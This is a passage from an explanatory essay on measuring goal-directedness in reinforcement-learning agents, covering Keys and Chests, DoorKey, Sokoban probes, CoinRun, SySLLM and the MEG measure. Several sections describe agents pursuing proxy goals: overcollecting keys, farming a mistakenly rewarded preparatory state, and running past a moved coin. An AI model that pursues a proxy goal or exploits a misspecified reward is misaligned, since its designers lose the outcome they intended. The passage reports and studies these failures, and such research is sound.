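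A few mazes with plentiful keys are not enough to correct this. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed such mazes into ordinary training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until those mazes made up about 10% of the total. Their theory explains why a small share may have no effect. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the mazes has surplus keys, an agent that performs perfectly in all the other mazes has an average return within α of the best possible. At α = 1%, ignoring the chests there lowers its average return by at most 0.01.

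They also tested methods that choose training mazes by regret, the best possible return in a maze minus the agent's actual return. An agent that overcollects keys has high regret in mazes with plentiful keys, so these methods train it on more of them. The most flexible method prevented overcollecting at every nonzero share of these mazes they tried, down to one in 100,000, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly.

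Designers usually have to estimate that return, for example by using the highest return the agent has achieved in the maze. With this estimate, the same method did worse than ordinary training. An agent is unlikely to open all three chests by luck, so the estimate tends to be too low. If the agent has never opened more than one chest in a maze and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, even though it misses the other two.

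In Keys and Chests, the reward was correct. A designer can produce a similar result by mistakenly rewarding the means, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows with a world of three states. The agent starts in a waiting state, passes through a preparatory state with a reward of −1, reaches a final state with a large reward, and then returns to the waiting state. It can also stay in the preparatory state indefinitely.

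Suppose the final reward is 20 and an attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer gives the preparatory state a reward of +1 instead of −1, the full cycle appears to earn 0.21 per step, while staying in the preparatory state appears to earn 1. The agent stays there and actually loses 1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the final reward is large enough and the waiting state is hard enough to leave.

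### An open door, a moved key and a missing goal

By the belief criterion, an agent that collects keys in order to open chests should stop when more keys no longer help. The Keys and Chests agent kept collecting keys, so its collecting was not goal-directed with respect to chests. It would also fail the desire criterion, at least until further training, because its network has no input for what a chest is currently worth. But the agent found keys in mazes it had never seen, so its collecting was not a fixed routine. It may be quite flexible in pursuing keys, and would probably go around a wall that blocked its way to one.

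We can work out how different kinds of agent would respond to a change in DoorKey. Suppose three agents have learned to solve the 5×5 layout described earlier. The first repeats a fixed list of eight actions. The second goes to any key it sees, then to the door and the goal. The third plans with an accurate model of the task and has noticed the change.

| Change | Fixed list of actions | Attraction to keys | Planner |
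|---|---|---|---|
| Door already open | fetches the key, toggles the door shut and walks into it | fetches the key, then goes to the goal | goes straight to the goal |
| Key moved | grasps at the empty square, then walks into the locked door | fetches the key from its new place | fetches the key from its new place |
| Goal removed | carries out the whole list | fetches the key | has no reason to fetch the key |

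Only a test with the door open clearly distinguishes an agent that is attracted to keys from one that plans to use them. Removing the goal is a weaker test, because a planner with nothing to gain might still pick up the key by chance. To account for this, an experimenter would need to run many episodes and compare the key with another useless object.

Real agents can fall between these types. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with useful and useless keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key that lay on one of them in 67% of runs.

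The model passed the open-door test most of the time, so it fetched keys largely based on whether they were useful, but some attraction to keys remained. The explanation of keys in its instructions may have drawn its attention to them.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Learning by trial and error can also produce something like planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free and has no built-in search procedure. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square and updating them three times before each move.

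Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the network's internal numbers as input. One probe used the 32 numbers for a square to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed a good deal about the agent's future moves.

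Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait. In some puzzles, the probes first showed a short route that could not work and then a longer one that could.

A probe can detect information that a network holds but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal numbers and watched what the agent did. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for one direction at the start of the long route. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself.

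The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, the researchers also added random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer changed | Walking route, probe's pattern | Walking route, random pattern | Box route, probe's pattern | Box route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
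| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the walking routes, but the probe's patterns consistently worked better in every layer. This is good evidence that the agent uses these internal routes to choose its moves.

The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker because it rests mostly on individual examples. The network is also unusually well suited to this kind of planning, since its memory has the same layout as the board and it computes several times per move. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

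An agent can also plan well for the wrong goal. A planner that valued keys for their own sake would take an efficient route to collect all the surplus keys in Keys and Chests. The Sokoban interventions changed the agent's route but not the value of putting boxes on targets, so they don't test the desire criterion.

An agent also may not have one consistent goal. Koch and colleagues trained another agent on CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. PPO trains a value estimate alongside the policy, and this estimate was highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from the place with the highest estimated value.

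### Judging purpose from many episodes

The last few steps of a successful episode can look deliberate even when the agent is acting at random. In BRIDGE's 5×5 DoorKey grid, a random agent succeeds about once in 100 episodes, so 100 recorded episodes have a 63% chance of including at least one success. A clip of one success is therefore weak evidence of purpose unless we know how many other episodes there were and how the clip was chosen.

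*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested whether a language model could describe an agent's behaviour from many episodes. It used MiniGrid's Unlock task, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. Of the three agents tested, two learned with PPO and one acted at random. One PPO agent could see everything in front of it, while the other could see only a three-by-three-square area. The table gives the results over 500 episodes.

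| Agent | Success rate | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 93% | 20 |
| Short-sighted | 77% | 44 |
| Random | 0% | 70 |

The random agent's success rate rounds to zero, but its rewards had a standard deviation of 0.01, so it must have opened the door at least once.

For each agent, the researchers turned 50 episodes into text and asked GPT-4 Turbo to summarise the behaviour. According to the summaries, the goal-directed agent turned towards the nearest key or door and usually finished in 15 to 25 steps. The short-sighted agent followed walls and reacted only to nearby objects. The random agent behaved without structure, repeatedly toggling doors and picking up and dropping keys without using them.

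Three experts who watched videos of the goal-directed agent agreed with most of its summary, which scored 0.86 out of 1 for accuracy. The summary scored lower, at 0.69, for how much it covered of what the experts had noticed themselves. The experts did not assess the random agent's summary.

Admoni and colleagues then asked 192 people to match summaries to agents by choosing among three videos of about 20 seconds for each summary. Participants did better than chance for all three agents, but written summaries gave no significant advantage over video highlights. Most participants still preferred the written ones, which suggests that people can find a clear explanation more informative than it is.

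The language model's task was also easier than that of an observer who sees only movements, because the text included the reward collected so far. More importantly, every episode followed the normal rules, with one useful key and one locked door. "Goal-directed" was only the researchers' name for their most successful agent. An agent that was merely attracted to keys could have received much the same summary. Distinguishing the two would require altered episodes, such as ones with the door already open.

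### A formal measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions if we assume it pursues a particular goal than if we assume it acts at random.

A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome and so defines the goal. For each U there is a family of softmax policies π_β, which favour useful actions more strongly as β, the inverse of the temperature, increases. For an agent with A possible actions, the measure is

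MEG(U) = max over β of the average of Σₜ [log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/A)]

where the average is over the agent's actual behaviour. Because β can vary, a clumsy agent can still count as partly goal-directed.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and can go left or right. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model of its behaviour gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the model's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has a log probability of log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG is 0 for a mouse that moves at random. It is 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese and for one that always avoids it, because the cheese's position predicts both behaviours equally well.

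Under the formula, a single lucky episode can give a misleading score. With seven actions, an eight-step episode can score at most 8 log 7, or about 15.6. A random agent that happens to take the shortest route in DoorKey could reach that maximum in one episode, although its true score is zero. Averaging over more episodes corrects the error.

More episodes in the training mazes of Keys and Chests don't help us choose between "collect keys" and "open chests" as U, because the two predict similar behaviour and an agent can score highly for both. The scores diverge only when some keys are useless. Similarly, an agent that follows a fixed list of actions can score as highly as a planner if the layout never changes.

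*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead proposes comparing a policy's probability under two methods of generating policies, one of which tends to produce more goal-directed ones. It divides the probability under that method by the probability under the other.

Koch and colleagues tested in a third way whether an agent can be goal-directed towards the wrong place. Their test compares two explanations of an agent's path through a gridworld: it was heading for some square, or it was a simple device reacting only to what lay directly ahead. They applied the test to artificial paths instead of trained agents. When the goal moved and the path still led to the old location, the test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent with a goal had produced it, the same as for paths to the correct location. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered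 at random whenever it was off that route.
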